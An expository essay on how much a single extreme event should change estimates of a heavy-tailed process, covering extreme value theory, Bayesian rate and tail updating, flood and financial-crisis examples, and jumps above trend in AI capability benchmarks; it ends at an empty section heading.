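# Learning from one extreme event in heavy-tailed processes, with application to jumps in AI capability

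## What are heavy tails, outliers and capability jumps?

Some processes, such as rainfall, earthquakes and terrorist attacks, occasionally produce an event far larger than any before it. Statisticians have to decide how much one such event should change their estimate of what comes next, and the answer depends a good deal on the distribution they assumed beforehand. Some distributions make a new record so unlikely that seeing one nearly proves the assumptions wrong, while others imply that a record will come sooner or later, so statisticians learn little from it.

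The same question came up in artificial intelligence in 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the straight line through its predecessors' scores. People interpreted this one data point differently. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi attributed the gap to the model's larger size. Other readers wondered whether a faster phase of progress had begun. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the technical report released with the model, that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

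### Thin tails and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its very large values. In a thin tail, the chance of exceeding x falls exponentially or faster as x grows. Human height has a tail like this. In a heavy tail the chance falls more slowly than exponentially, and the best-known case is the power law:

P(X > x) ∝ x^−α

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α wherever one starts. With α = 1.5, values past 20 are about a third as common as values past 10, and values past 2,000 are about a third as common as values past 1,000. At α = 2 or below the variance is infinite. At α = 1 or below so is the mean, and the average of a sample never settles down however much data comes in. (Some papers give the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1.)

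The probability of a value above 10 is e^−10, or about 0.00005, under an exponential distribution with mean 1. It is 10^−1.5, or about 0.03, under a Pareto distribution (a pure power law) with minimum 1 and α = 1.5. Part of that gap comes from scale, since this Pareto has a mean of 3, and an exponential with mean 3 would exceed 10 about as often. The shape of the tail matters at larger values. The probability of exceeding 100 is one in a thousand under the Pareto and about three in a quadrillion under the exponential with mean 3.

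The contrast is sharpest when we know only that a value has passed 10 and want to estimate by how much. Under the exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected overshoot is 1, as it is for any other level. Under the Pareto distribution, it is 20, and it grows in proportion to the level passed.

An outlier is an observation far outside the range a stated model predicts, so whether a value is an outlier depends on the model. A value above 10 has a 1 in 22,000 chance under the first exponential and a 1 in 32 chance under the Pareto. Some researchers believe that a few events, which they call dragon kings, are too large even for the power law that fits the smaller ones.

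### Two models for extremes

Nobody knows the full distribution of daily rainfall well enough to estimate the chance of a thousand-year storm from it. Extreme value theory avoids this problem by modelling only the largest observations. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) describes the two usual ways to select them. An analyst can take the maximum of each block of data, such as the wettest day of each year, or every observation above some high threshold.

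Thresholds are the easier place to start. Call the threshold u. Under mild conditions on the data, the amount by which an observation exceeds u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y − u > x | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, determines the kind of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ). If ξ is negative, no event can exceed the threshold by more than −σ/ξ.

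Block maxima follow a companion formula, the generalized extreme value distribution, with the same ξ:

P(M ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/τ]^(−1/ξ)}

The two are closely linked. Suppose events larger than x arrive independently, at an average rate of λ(x) a year. The year's maximum M is at most x exactly when no such event arrives, which has probability e^−λ(x). In the formula, the bracketed term raised to its exponent is the rate λ(x) for generalized Pareto exceedances, and μ and τ set its location and scale.

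This generality requires a lot of data. A very high threshold leaves few exceedances, but a low one includes ordinary values that carry no information about the tail. Belzile and Davison suggest twenty exceedances as a practical minimum. Even fifty give an uncertain estimate of ξ. If the true value is 2/3, their large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.24, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.1. That range includes both tails with finite variance and tails with no finite mean.

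Engineers usually express such results as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. The T-year return level is the level that the annual maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. A hundred-year flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, so a town has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one in thirty years. Going from the hundred-year to the thousand-year level adds about 2.3σ if the tail is exponential, but multiplies the level by about 4.6 if the tail is a power law with α = 1.5.

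### What one observation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose someone considers the exponential with mean 1 a hundred times as likely as the Pareto, and then observes a value above 10. The likelihood ratio is nearly 700 in favour of the Pareto, so this single observation reverses a strong opinion, moving the odds on the Pareto from 1:100 to about 7:1. Someone already sure of the Pareto would have no reason to change distributions. If the value were equally improbable under both hypotheses, the odds would not change, however surprising the value was.

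A second rule follows from the same algebra. For any hypothesis H and any possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Today's probability is the weighted average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, so if seeing E would raise it, not seeing E must lower it. In the example, each value below 10 multiplies the odds on the Pareto by about 0.97, and twenty in a row cut the odds nearly in half. With rare events, many small decreases usually balance one large increase, and the small decreases are easy to forget. A forecaster who would treat a jump in AI scores as a sign of faster progress should have grown slightly more doubtful of it with every release that stayed on the trend line.

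### How to measure a jump in capability

A capability jump is a gain well above what the previous trend predicted for that date. To find one, an analyst needs a scale that covers several years of AI models. No single test provides such a scale, because models reach the top of most tests within months or a few years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build a scale by stitching many tests together. They assume that the score of an AI model on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

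score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is the steepness of the curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A single fit to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks estimates every C, D and s together, so two AI models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Plotting C against time gives a roughly straight line, with the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year. The fit doesn't use release dates, so this trend is a finding rather than an artifact of the method.

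The research group Epoch AI maintains a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By Epoch AI's count, it combines 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. Ten points should mean the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. That alone makes a slight bend in the ECI trend weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. Old scores also shift a little when new results are added.

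Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses data on about 300 AI models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Only a few results connect the two sets, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable. Anthropic fits its trend line to the best score of each of its AI models, leaving out models that did not advance the frontier. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit 100 times, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. This is a drawback for detecting jumps, because existing tests measure an AI model less precisely the further it leaps ahead.

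The main alternative to an index is the time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve for the probability of success against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%. It measures difficulty by how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI model works. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

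Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but equal multiples of them are not equal gains. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The longest horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed the older ones less. Such an error can create or hide a jump because it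 mainly affects the newest points.

To measure a jump on a given scale, one fits a line to the scores of earlier frontier models, extends it to the new model's release date, and subtracts the line's value from the new model's score. If the line rises 15 points a year and the new model lands 5 points above it, the jump is 5 points, or four months of progress at the earlier rate. On an index of cybersecurity tests, Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. The comparison has to be with the line rather than the previous release, because a company that waits a year between releases will show a large rise over its last model even if nothing unusual has happened.

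Deciding whether the slope of the trend line has changed is harder. Ho and colleagues fit two straight segments with a break between them and report an acceleration if the second is steep enough relative to the first. On simulated data in which progress never sped up, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. By Bayes' rule, a report with that false positive rate can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, so it is little more than a reason to look more closely.

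### Level, pace and tail

Even when a jump is measured perfectly, it is still unclear what to conclude from it, because it can be evidence about three separate things: the present level of capability, the future pace of progress, and the size of future jumps.

A jump is the most direct evidence about the level of capability. If the measurement is sound, AI models are now better than the old trend line implied. The jump alone doesn't show whether the pace of progress has changed. It may be a step, which is a one-time rise in level after which progress continues at its old speed, or it may come from a slope change, which is a lasting change in speed. Take the AI model that scored 5 points above a trend line of 15 points a year. A step of 5 points would explain that score, but so would a doubling of pace four months earlier, and the score fits both equally well. Six months later, the frontier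 should still be about 5 points above the old line if there was a step, and about 12.5 points above it if the pace doubled.

A one-off jump and a steeper trend can happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with earlier AI models. On three of four measures, a one-off jump plus a trend two to three times as steep fit best. The fourth measure, which gives AI models few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

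Forecasters often revise their estimates of the current level and the pace of progress together. In January 2026, when the longest AI time horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. If the result had changed only the level, ten more months at the old pace of a little under two doublings a year would have given a forecast of 30 to 40 hours. Reaching 100 hours in that time requires a doubling about every three and a quarter months, so most of the revision was about pace. Cotra based it on more than this one score, also citing AI agents that had built a web browser and a compiler.

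Pace is also the better measured of the two. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human task times through METR's whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

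An extreme event can change the belief about the tail without changing the beliefs about level and pace. A hydrologist who records an enormous flood need not think that the river now normally runs higher, or that it is rising faster each year, but will certainly revise the estimate of the hundred-year flood. The same could happen with AI progress. Suppose every release after a seven-month jump falls back to the old trend line. The level and pace are then what they would have been without the jump, but the estimated chance of a twelve-month jump should be higher than before, because the record now contains one of seven months. How much higher depends on the tail exponent, which is hard to estimate from a handful of frontier releases.

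## How far should one extreme event move the estimated rate and tail?

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a single event, however terrible, should usually change people's estimates very little, because anyone who expected such events at some rate has already accounted for this one.

Alexander's main example is the origin of COVID-19. Before the pandemic, someone might have given equal weight to two theories, that laboratory leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or that they do so in 10%, for an overall estimate of about 21%. Proof that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory would shift the weights to about 76:24 and raise the estimate to 27.5%, while proof that it did not would lower it to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably also want to ban it at 20%, so on this view the answer matters much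 less than the dispute over it suggests.

The essay treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 the same way. An analyst in 2000 could have fitted a power law to earlier attacks, concluded that an enormous one would happen every, say, fifty years, and set the counter-terrorism budget to match. When the attack came, the analyst would have had no reason to change the budget. The case against updating is stronger for common events. The list of American mass shootings has more than a hundred entries, so the politics of the latest gunman can hardly change the overall proportions.

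Alexander also describes what happens to people who update too much. After the fraud at the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, members of the effective altruism movement, which had been close to its founder, concluded that people should denounce a suspicious chief executive early and that companies need strong boards. Then OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, and people drew the opposite lessons. Someone who learns as much as possible from each case will swing between trusting chief executives too much and trusting them too little.

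Alexander lists several exceptions. An investigation may show that a group has changed its methods, in which case the old rate no longer applies. The event may be one that the forecaster thought nearly impossible. A shocking event can also matter politically even when it teaches nobody anything new, because everyone who wanted action sees that others are now ready to act. *Against Recent Events* argues similarly from history that a few events each century change billions of lives, but most recent news is tiny compared with the whole human record.

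*How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, a hostile reply, objects that the origin of COVID-19 matters a great deal because the public should know if reckless experiments are killing people around the world. That is a good reason to investigate the origin, but it concerns blame and prevention more than the forecast.

Other objections do affect the forecast. A successful attack can attract imitators, and the response to it can make the next one harder, so the event itself may change the rate. Many people had never thought about laboratory leaks before 2020, so they had no considered estimate to limit how far they updated. An event's size also provides information that a count leaves out. A seismologist with records of a million small earthquakes would be wrong to treat the largest ever recorded as just one more, because small earthquakes are poor evidence of how large one can get.

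There is also a problem in the lab-leak sum. If the only theories are 10% and 33%, no evidence of any kind can push the estimate past 33%, so the update has to be small. Replace the 10% theory with a 1% theory and the starting estimate is 17%, but one confirmed leak nearly doubles it, to 32%. In general, if p is the uncertain probability of an event per decade, one occurrence multiplies the expected value of p by

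1 + (standard deviation of p / mean of p)²

This gives 1.29 for Alexander's two theories and 1.89 for the altered pair. The size of the update depends on how unsure the forecaster was, which a single number such as "20% per decade" doesn't show.

### Updating the rate

Suppose again that events arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, which makes them a Poisson process. The forecaster doesn't know λ, and a convenient way to describe beliefs about it is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

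λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a/b. The number a is the shape, and b is measured in years. The probability of n events in t years is proportional to λ^n e^(−λt), so multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + t in place of b. The new expected rate is

(a + n) / (b + t)

In effect the forecaster begins with a imaginary events in b imaginary years and then adds the real ones.

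For example, a newcomer and a veteran might both expect one event in 50 years. The newcomer's belief has shape 0.5, equivalent to having seen half an event in 25 years. The veteran's has shape 5, equivalent to five events in 250 years. One event then occurs in the first ten years. The newcomer's expected rate rises to 1.5/35, or one event in 23 years, which is 2.1 times the old rate. The veteran's rises to 6/260, or one in 43 years, only 1.15 times the old rate. Alexander's claim therefore holds only for the veteran.

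The two were about equally surprised. Before the decade began, the newcomer would have put the chance of at least one event at 15% and the veteran at 18%. But the newcomer considered a much wider range of rates possible. The newcomer's 90% range runs from one event in 13 years to one in about 13,000, while the veteran's runs from one in 27 years to one in 127. An event in the first decade is strong evidence against the slow end of the newcomer's range, which the veteran had already ruled out.

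*Constrained Noninformative Priors* (Atwood, 1994) provides a justification for the newcomer's shape of 0.5. Atwood wanted a starting belief for nuclear safety studies, where engineers often have a rough idea of a failure rate but almost no failures to count. The standard "ignorant" starting belief can be absurd in such work, because its mean for the probability that a piece of equipment fails when needed is one half. Atwood instead fixed the mean at a realistic value and made the belief otherwise as uninformative as possible. For a Poisson rate, the result is a gamma distribution with shape 1/2, so a forecaster who has only a sensible guess at the average should react roughly as the newcomer does. Other choices are defensible, and the choice matters most when events are few, as Kerman found in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*.

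Quiet decades count too. If nothing had happened in the ten years, the newcomer's estimate would have fallen from one event in 50 years to one in 70, and the veteran's to one in 52. After an event, it takes 40 further quiet years to bring either of them back to one in 50, because one event in 50 years is exactly what both expected at the start. Neither has any reason to return to the old estimate after five or ten years. (The sum also treats the decade as one the forecasters would have examined anyway; if the event prompted the analysis, the estimate needs a correction.)

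Being confident about the rate of a class of events requires either a long record of them or a trustworthy way to infer their rate from something else. Alexander's terrorism analyst has no record of enormous attacks. The one-in-fifty-years figure comes from extending a power law fitted to smaller attacks, so the analyst can be only as sure of it as of the tail exponent.

### Updating the tail

Suppose the values above a threshold u follow a power law with exponent α. The probability that one of them is at least e^y times the threshold is then

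P(X > u·e^y | X > u) = e^(−αy)

So if we divide each value by the threshold and take the natural logarithm, the results, called log excesses, follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* (Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova, 2019) builds its methods on this fact. If there are k log excesses and they add up to S, their joint probability density is α^k e^(−αS), which is greatest at α = k/S. The maximum likelihood estimate of 1/α is therefore the mean log excess, S/k, known as the Hill estimator.

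If 20 exceedances have a mean log excess of 0.5, their log excesses sum to 10 and the estimated α is 2. Adding one event 50 times as large as the threshold, with a log excess of 3.91, brings the sum to 13.91 over 21 events and the mean to 0.66, so the estimated α falls to 1.51. Under the old estimate, the chance that an exceedance would be at least this large was 50^−2, or 1 in 2,500. Under the new estimate, it is about 1 in 370, nearly seven times as high.

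The same event changes the estimates much less when the record is longer. With 200 earlier exceedances and the same mean log excess of 0.5, α falls only to 1.93, and the chance of another event that large becomes about 1.3 times as high. A new observation moves the mean log excess by its distance from the old mean divided by the new number of exceedances, so with ten times as much data the shift is roughly a tenth as large. *Against Recent Events* is right that all of human history provides far more evidence than last year's news, but only the events above the threshold count toward the tail estimate.

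The estimator uses logarithms, so a much larger event would have lowered the estimate of α only somewhat further. If the event had been 500 times the threshold instead of 50 times, the estimate would have been 1.30 instead of 1.51. A plain average is much more sensitive to one extreme value. If the first 20 values averaged twice the threshold, as expected when α is 2, adding one value 50 times the threshold would more than double the average.

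Small changes in α still have large effects far out in the tail. After the event of 50 times the threshold, the estimated chance of an event 500 times the threshold rises 21-fold, while the estimated chance of one 50 times the threshold rises sevenfold. How far to update on the tail therefore depends on the size of event in question.

The Hill estimator is more precise than the generalized Pareto fit of the previous section, but it achieves this by assuming that the tail is a power law. Its standard error is (1/α)/√k, which is 0.11 for the first 20 exceedances, a third of the error from the generalized Pareto fit. The Hill estimator also depends on where zero lies on the scale, so the same temperature record gives different exponents in Celsius and kelvin.

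The estimate of α also depends on the threshold. Analysts sometimes keep the top 10% of the data, or the √n largest of n values. With 400 observations, the first rule keeps 40 and the second keeps 20, and Schneider and colleagues point out that neither has a theoretical justification. Using summer rainfall data from Padua, Belzile and Davison found that the hundred-year level from Hill's method kept rising as they included more of the data, while the level from a generalized Pareto fit stayed nearly constant. An analyst who reports a change in α after an extreme event should check that moving the threshold doesn't change α by as much.

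### Carrying the uncertainty forward

The sevenfold rise compares two point estimates, and the one made before the event was imprecise. With 20 exceedances, the 95% interval for α ran from about 1.4 to 3.6, which already included the new estimate of 1.51. A forecaster who quoted 1 in 2,500 before the event treated α as known to be 2, then revised it afterwards as if it had always been uncertain.

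The predictive distribution avoids this by averaging over every α that the data allow. Start with a belief proportional to 1/α, a conventional way to express ignorance about a positive number. After k exceedances with total log excess S, the belief about α is a gamma distribution with shape k and S in the place of b, so the arithmetic is the same as for the rate. Averaging e^(−αy) over this distribution gives

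P(next exceedance > u·e^y) = (1 + y/S)^(−k)

With 20 exceedances and S = 10, the chance that the next exceedance is at least 50 times the threshold is 0.0014. One such event raises that chance about fourfold, to 0.0055.

| Earlier exceedances | Method | Chance before | Chance after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Best estimate of α | 0.0004 | 0.0027 | 6.8 times |
| 20 | Predictive distribution | 0.0014 | 0.0055 | 4.1 times |
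| 200 | Best estimate of α | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 1.3 times |
| 200 | Predictive distribution | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 1.3 times |

The predictive chance, which averages over possible values of α, is higher than the chance from a single estimate of α both before and after the event, and it rises by less. Before the event, α might have been 1.5 or 2.5. A huge event is seven times as likely with an exponent of 1.5 as with an exponent of 2, while an exponent of 2.5 can only reduce a chance that was already small. The average is therefore well above the value for α = 2. It rises by less after the event because it already allowed for a heavier tail.

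The newcomer was less sure than the veteran and updated more, but both stated their uncertainty beforehand and followed Bayes' rule. The forecaster whose estimate rose sevenfold did not. Someone certain that α was 2 would have left the estimate at 1 in 2,500 after the event, while someone with the uncertainty that 20 exceedances justify would have raised it about fourfold. A forecaster gets a sevenfold rise only by ignoring that uncertainty before the event and admitting it afterwards. Alexander's advice to settle on a distribution beforehand is sound, provided that the distribution includes uncertainty about its own exponent.

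The predictive distribution is reasonable to use for events somewhat larger than those on record, but at 50,000 times the threshold it mostly reflects the starting assumptions. The predictive chance of an event that large, based on the first 20 exceedances, is about a thousand times the chance under α = 2. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that α is much lower than estimated, so it depends heavily on the starting belief about α. The predictive distribution also has no finite mean, even though the best estimate of α implies one.

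### How often a record should fall

The calculations above assume a power law, but the probability that the next observation will be a record can be found without assuming any particular distribution. It requires only that the observations be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Each of n + 1 exchangeable observations is equally likely to be the largest (ignoring ties), so the last one is a record with probability 1/(n + 1). The 21st exceedance in the example had a 4.8% chance of being larger than the other 20. A hundred years of annual rainfall maxima should include about five records, counting the first year.

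This holds for thin tails as well as heavy ones, so a new record alone isn't evidence about the tail, but the margin by which it beats the old one is. Under a power law, a new record is at least double the old one with probability 2^−α, which is 1/4 when α is 2 and 1/2 when α is 1. In the worked example, if α were 2, the largest of the first 20 exceedances would typically have been about 5.4 times the threshold, and a value that beat this would reach 50 times the threshold with a probability of only about 1 in 85. This margin lowered the estimate of α much more than the fall of the record did.

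If a hundred-year series contains fifteen records instead of the expected five or so, the observations are probably not exchangeable, usually because there is a trend. AI scores have such a trend, since progress makes nearly every frontier model a record. The 1/(n + 1) rule could therefore apply only to the sizes of the jumps above trend.

### How people update in practice

Flood insurance purchases in the United States show how a population responds to extreme events. Homeowners decide each year whether to hold a policy, and a flood does not raise the price, because the federal government sets premiums by flood zone. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared the number of policies per person before and after large regional floods. In flooded communities, that number rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the next year at 9% above its pre-flood level. It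 then fell steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The pattern repeated when a second flood hit the same community.

One more flood should only slightly change the risk estimate of a homeowner who knows the local history. Most communities have decades of flood records and detailed public maps, and Gallagher found no sign that floods in one year made floods in the next more likely. For a simulated Bayesian who gave equal weight to every year since 1958, the jump after a flood was generally too small and the decline too slow to match the observed behaviour. A model that discounts old floods fitted much better. If each year's evidence counted for 10% less than the next year's, for example, a homeowner would never have more than about ten years' worth of evidence, however long the record. One new flood would then move the estimate a lot, and ten years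 later it would keep only about a third of its weight.

The number of policies also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. The rise was no larger when the two communities had similar flood histories, although the flood should then be more relevant. Writing for a general audience, Gallagher contrasted these results with an earlier study of a cluster of cancer cases, in which people seemed to use the evidence well. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, while the floods were spread over decades.

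Migration is a possible explanation besides forgetting, because newcomers to a town may know only the floods since they arrived. When Gallagher added typical migration, about 5.5% of residents a year, to the simulation, versions without any discounting could often match the data. The evidence for this explanation was mixed. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, as it requires, but counties with more migration did not respond more strongly to a flood.

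Buying insurance is also an imperfect measure of belief. In *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions*, Cai and Song (2015) had farmers play an insurance game with simulated disasters. The game raised real purchases of weather insurance by 46%, but the farmers' estimates of the probability of disaster did not explain the increase. Telling farmers the actual probability also raised purchases, and when farmers received both treatments, the information had the larger effect. Some of the response to real floods may likewise come from the experience itself, with little change in people's estimates of the risk.

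A spike in insurance purchases after a flood doesn't prove that people overreacted, because they may have had too little insurance before. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* reports that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk flood zones buy flood insurance, even though premiums are only two-thirds of what it costs to insure them. Gallagher, who took most premiums to be 30–40% above expected damage, was less sure that buying more would be an improvement. The quick return to the old level of purchases is harder to defend, because a flood that was worth learning from should still count in people's estimates of the risk nine years later.

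The financial crisis of 2008 may have had a more lasting effect on beliefs. *The Tail That Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2020) tries to explain why US output stayed far below its old trend after the crisis. In the paper's model, businesses and households don't know the distribution of economic shocks, so they estimate it each year from the data since 1950 using, in effect, a smoothed histogram. In 2007 their estimated chance of a year in which productive capital loses more than a tenth of its value was almost zero. By 2009 it was about 2.5%, close to the 3.3% they would get by simply counting two bad years in sixty.

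Such a belief fades slowly because every year stays in the histogram. Thirty calm years after 2009 would reduce the share of bad years from two in sixty to two in ninety, and the estimated chance would still be around 1.7%. Kozlowski and colleagues simulated 30 years without another crisis and found that output was nearly as depressed as when crises could recur. In the long run the new beliefs lowered output by 10.6%, compared with an actual shortfall from trend of about 12% in 2014. When the people in the model knew the full distribution from the start, and so learned nothing from the crisis, the economy recovered. An ordinary recession had no such lasting effect because it hardly changed anyone's estimate of the tail.

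As with the exponent, the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the people in the model had assumed a normal distribution, every ordinary year would have refined their estimate of its variance, and therefore of the tail, so the effect of 2008 would have worn off sooner. With the smoothed histogram they use instead, the estimate of the tail depends almost entirely on extreme years. The histogram also assigns almost no probability to events outside past experience, so the first crisis is a greater shock to them than it would be to someone who expected a heavy tail.

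All of this shows how people would behave if they learned this way, but the direct evidence on what people actually believe is weaker. An index based on stock option prices stayed high for years after 2008, and so did Google searches for "financial crisis". The index rises when investors pay more for protection against a crash. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other market data they cite, such as low interest rates, fit rival explanations equally well.

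They also tested whether a longer data history would have reduced the crisis's lasting effect on output. They doubled the sample by inventing data for 1890 to 1949, with shocks like those of 2008 and 2009 placed in 1929 and 1930. The effect shrank only a little, because a second crisis in 120 years still roughly doubles the estimated rate of crises.

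## Should the event that prompted the analysis be counted in it?

Flood agencies tend to commission a new risk study just after a river has flooded, so the last observation in the data is often the largest. If the analysts treat it as an ordinary draw, they overstate the risk, because a quiet year would not have prompted the study. If they leave it out, they lose the observation most informative about the tail and probably understate the risk.

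A simple count shows the overstatement. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and an analyst estimates that chance by dividing the number of disasters by the number of years. Over a period fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average. If the analyst instead waits for the first disaster, in year N, the estimate is 1/N, which averages about 4.7%. Much of the excess comes from early disasters. For example, a disaster in the fifth year gives an estimate of 20%.

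### The Venezuelan rainfall of December 1999

On 15 December 1999, 410.4 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía airport on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous daily record. Another 120 mm fell the day before and 290 mm the day after. The landslides and debris flows that followed killed an estimated 30,000 people.

The airport's daily record went back to 1961 and its annual maxima to 1951. After the disaster, the hydrologists González and Córdova fitted a Gumbel distribution, which is the generalized extreme value distribution with the shape parameter ξ fixed at zero, to the annual maxima from before 1999. It implied a return period of more than 17 million years. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, went back to the same record and found the event much more plausible. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment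 of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, compared the return periods that different models would have given without the 1999 event:

| Model fitted to data before the event | Best estimate of the parameters | Averaged over their uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Annual maxima, ξ fixed at zero | 17.6 million years | 2.17 million years |
| Annual maxima, ξ estimated | 4,280 years | 660 years |
| Daily rainfall, one season | not given | 260 years |
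| Daily rainfall, two seasons | not given | 131 years |

Estimating ξ made the largest difference, dividing the return period by about 4,000. Anyone who uses a Gumbel distribution assumes an exponential tail before looking at the data, and forty or fifty annual maxima are too few to justify that assumption.

Averaging over parameter uncertainty with the predictive distribution shortened the return period by a further factor of six to eight, because the heaviest plausible tails dominate the average. The daily data then provided many more large values than the annual maxima, and separating the wet and dry seasons halved the return period again.

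Under the two-season model, the chance of such a day within fifty years was about one in three. *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (Coles, Pericchi and Sisson, 2003) concluded that the rainfall was "extreme, but not implausible" given the earlier record.

These models left the event out of the data, but the people who built them knew about it and could keep improving a model until its answer was less embarrassing. Sisson and colleagues checked one choice, the number of seasons, by letting the data determine it, and the return period changed only from 131 years to 130. They also tried the approach on San Juan in Puerto Rico, where the airport's record contained no comparable disaster. There the hundred-year daily rainfall was 232 mm under the best-fitting Gumbel distribution and 416 mm when they estimated ξ and averaged over the uncertainty. So the method raises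 estimates even where no disaster has prompted its use, but nobody knows yet whether the higher figure is right. Hydrologists objected that its thousand-year levels, around 1,400 mm, were physically unrealistic.

Süveges and Davison (2010) explained the failure differently in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the heaviest rainfall of December to April, leaving out December 1999. With a threshold at the 97th percentile of daily rainfall, ξ was 0.27 and the return period was about 600 years. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, ξ was −0.03 and the return period was 30 million years. Neither fit looked poor on the usual plots. The higher threshold gave the absurd answer, even though in theory the generalized Pareto approximation should improve as the threshold rises.

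They suggested that the record mixes several types of storm. Convective storms, cold fronts and winds forced up over mountains all bring rain to this coast, and each may have its own tail. A frequent type with a thin tail could produce most of the values near the 99th percentile, while a rarer type with a heavy tail could occasionally produce an enormous one.

Suppose that 98% of heavy rainfalls exceed the threshold by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 25 mm, and that the other 2% follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1 and a scale of 20 mm. The common type outnumbers the rare one by about five to one among rainfalls at least 100 mm over the threshold, but the rare type outnumbers the common one by more than 8,000 to one among those at least 400 mm over it. A single curve fitted to the values around 100 mm would therefore mostly describe the common type, which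 is very unlikely to have caused the disaster.

Wet days also come in clusters, as the three days in December did. Süveges and Davison objected that Coles and Pericchi had treated exceedances as independent, and that their threshold, near the 96th percentile, was lower than the diagnostic plots supported. Coles and Pericchi's figure of about 150 years may therefore be partly due to luck. If the mixture explanation is right, averaging over ξ only partly fixed the problem. A better fix would need information about the weather that produces each storm, and even then a 39-year record would contain few storms of a rare type.

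The effect of counting the event depends on the model. In the two-season model of Sisson and colleagues, counting it cut the return period from 131 years to 70. With Süveges and Davison's lower threshold, the return period fell from 600 years to 65, and with the higher one from 30 million to 300. If including one observation changes the estimate by a factor of 100,000, the model was badly wrong or overconfident before the event, and a rule about whether to count the event won't fix it.

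### Correcting for when the analysis stops

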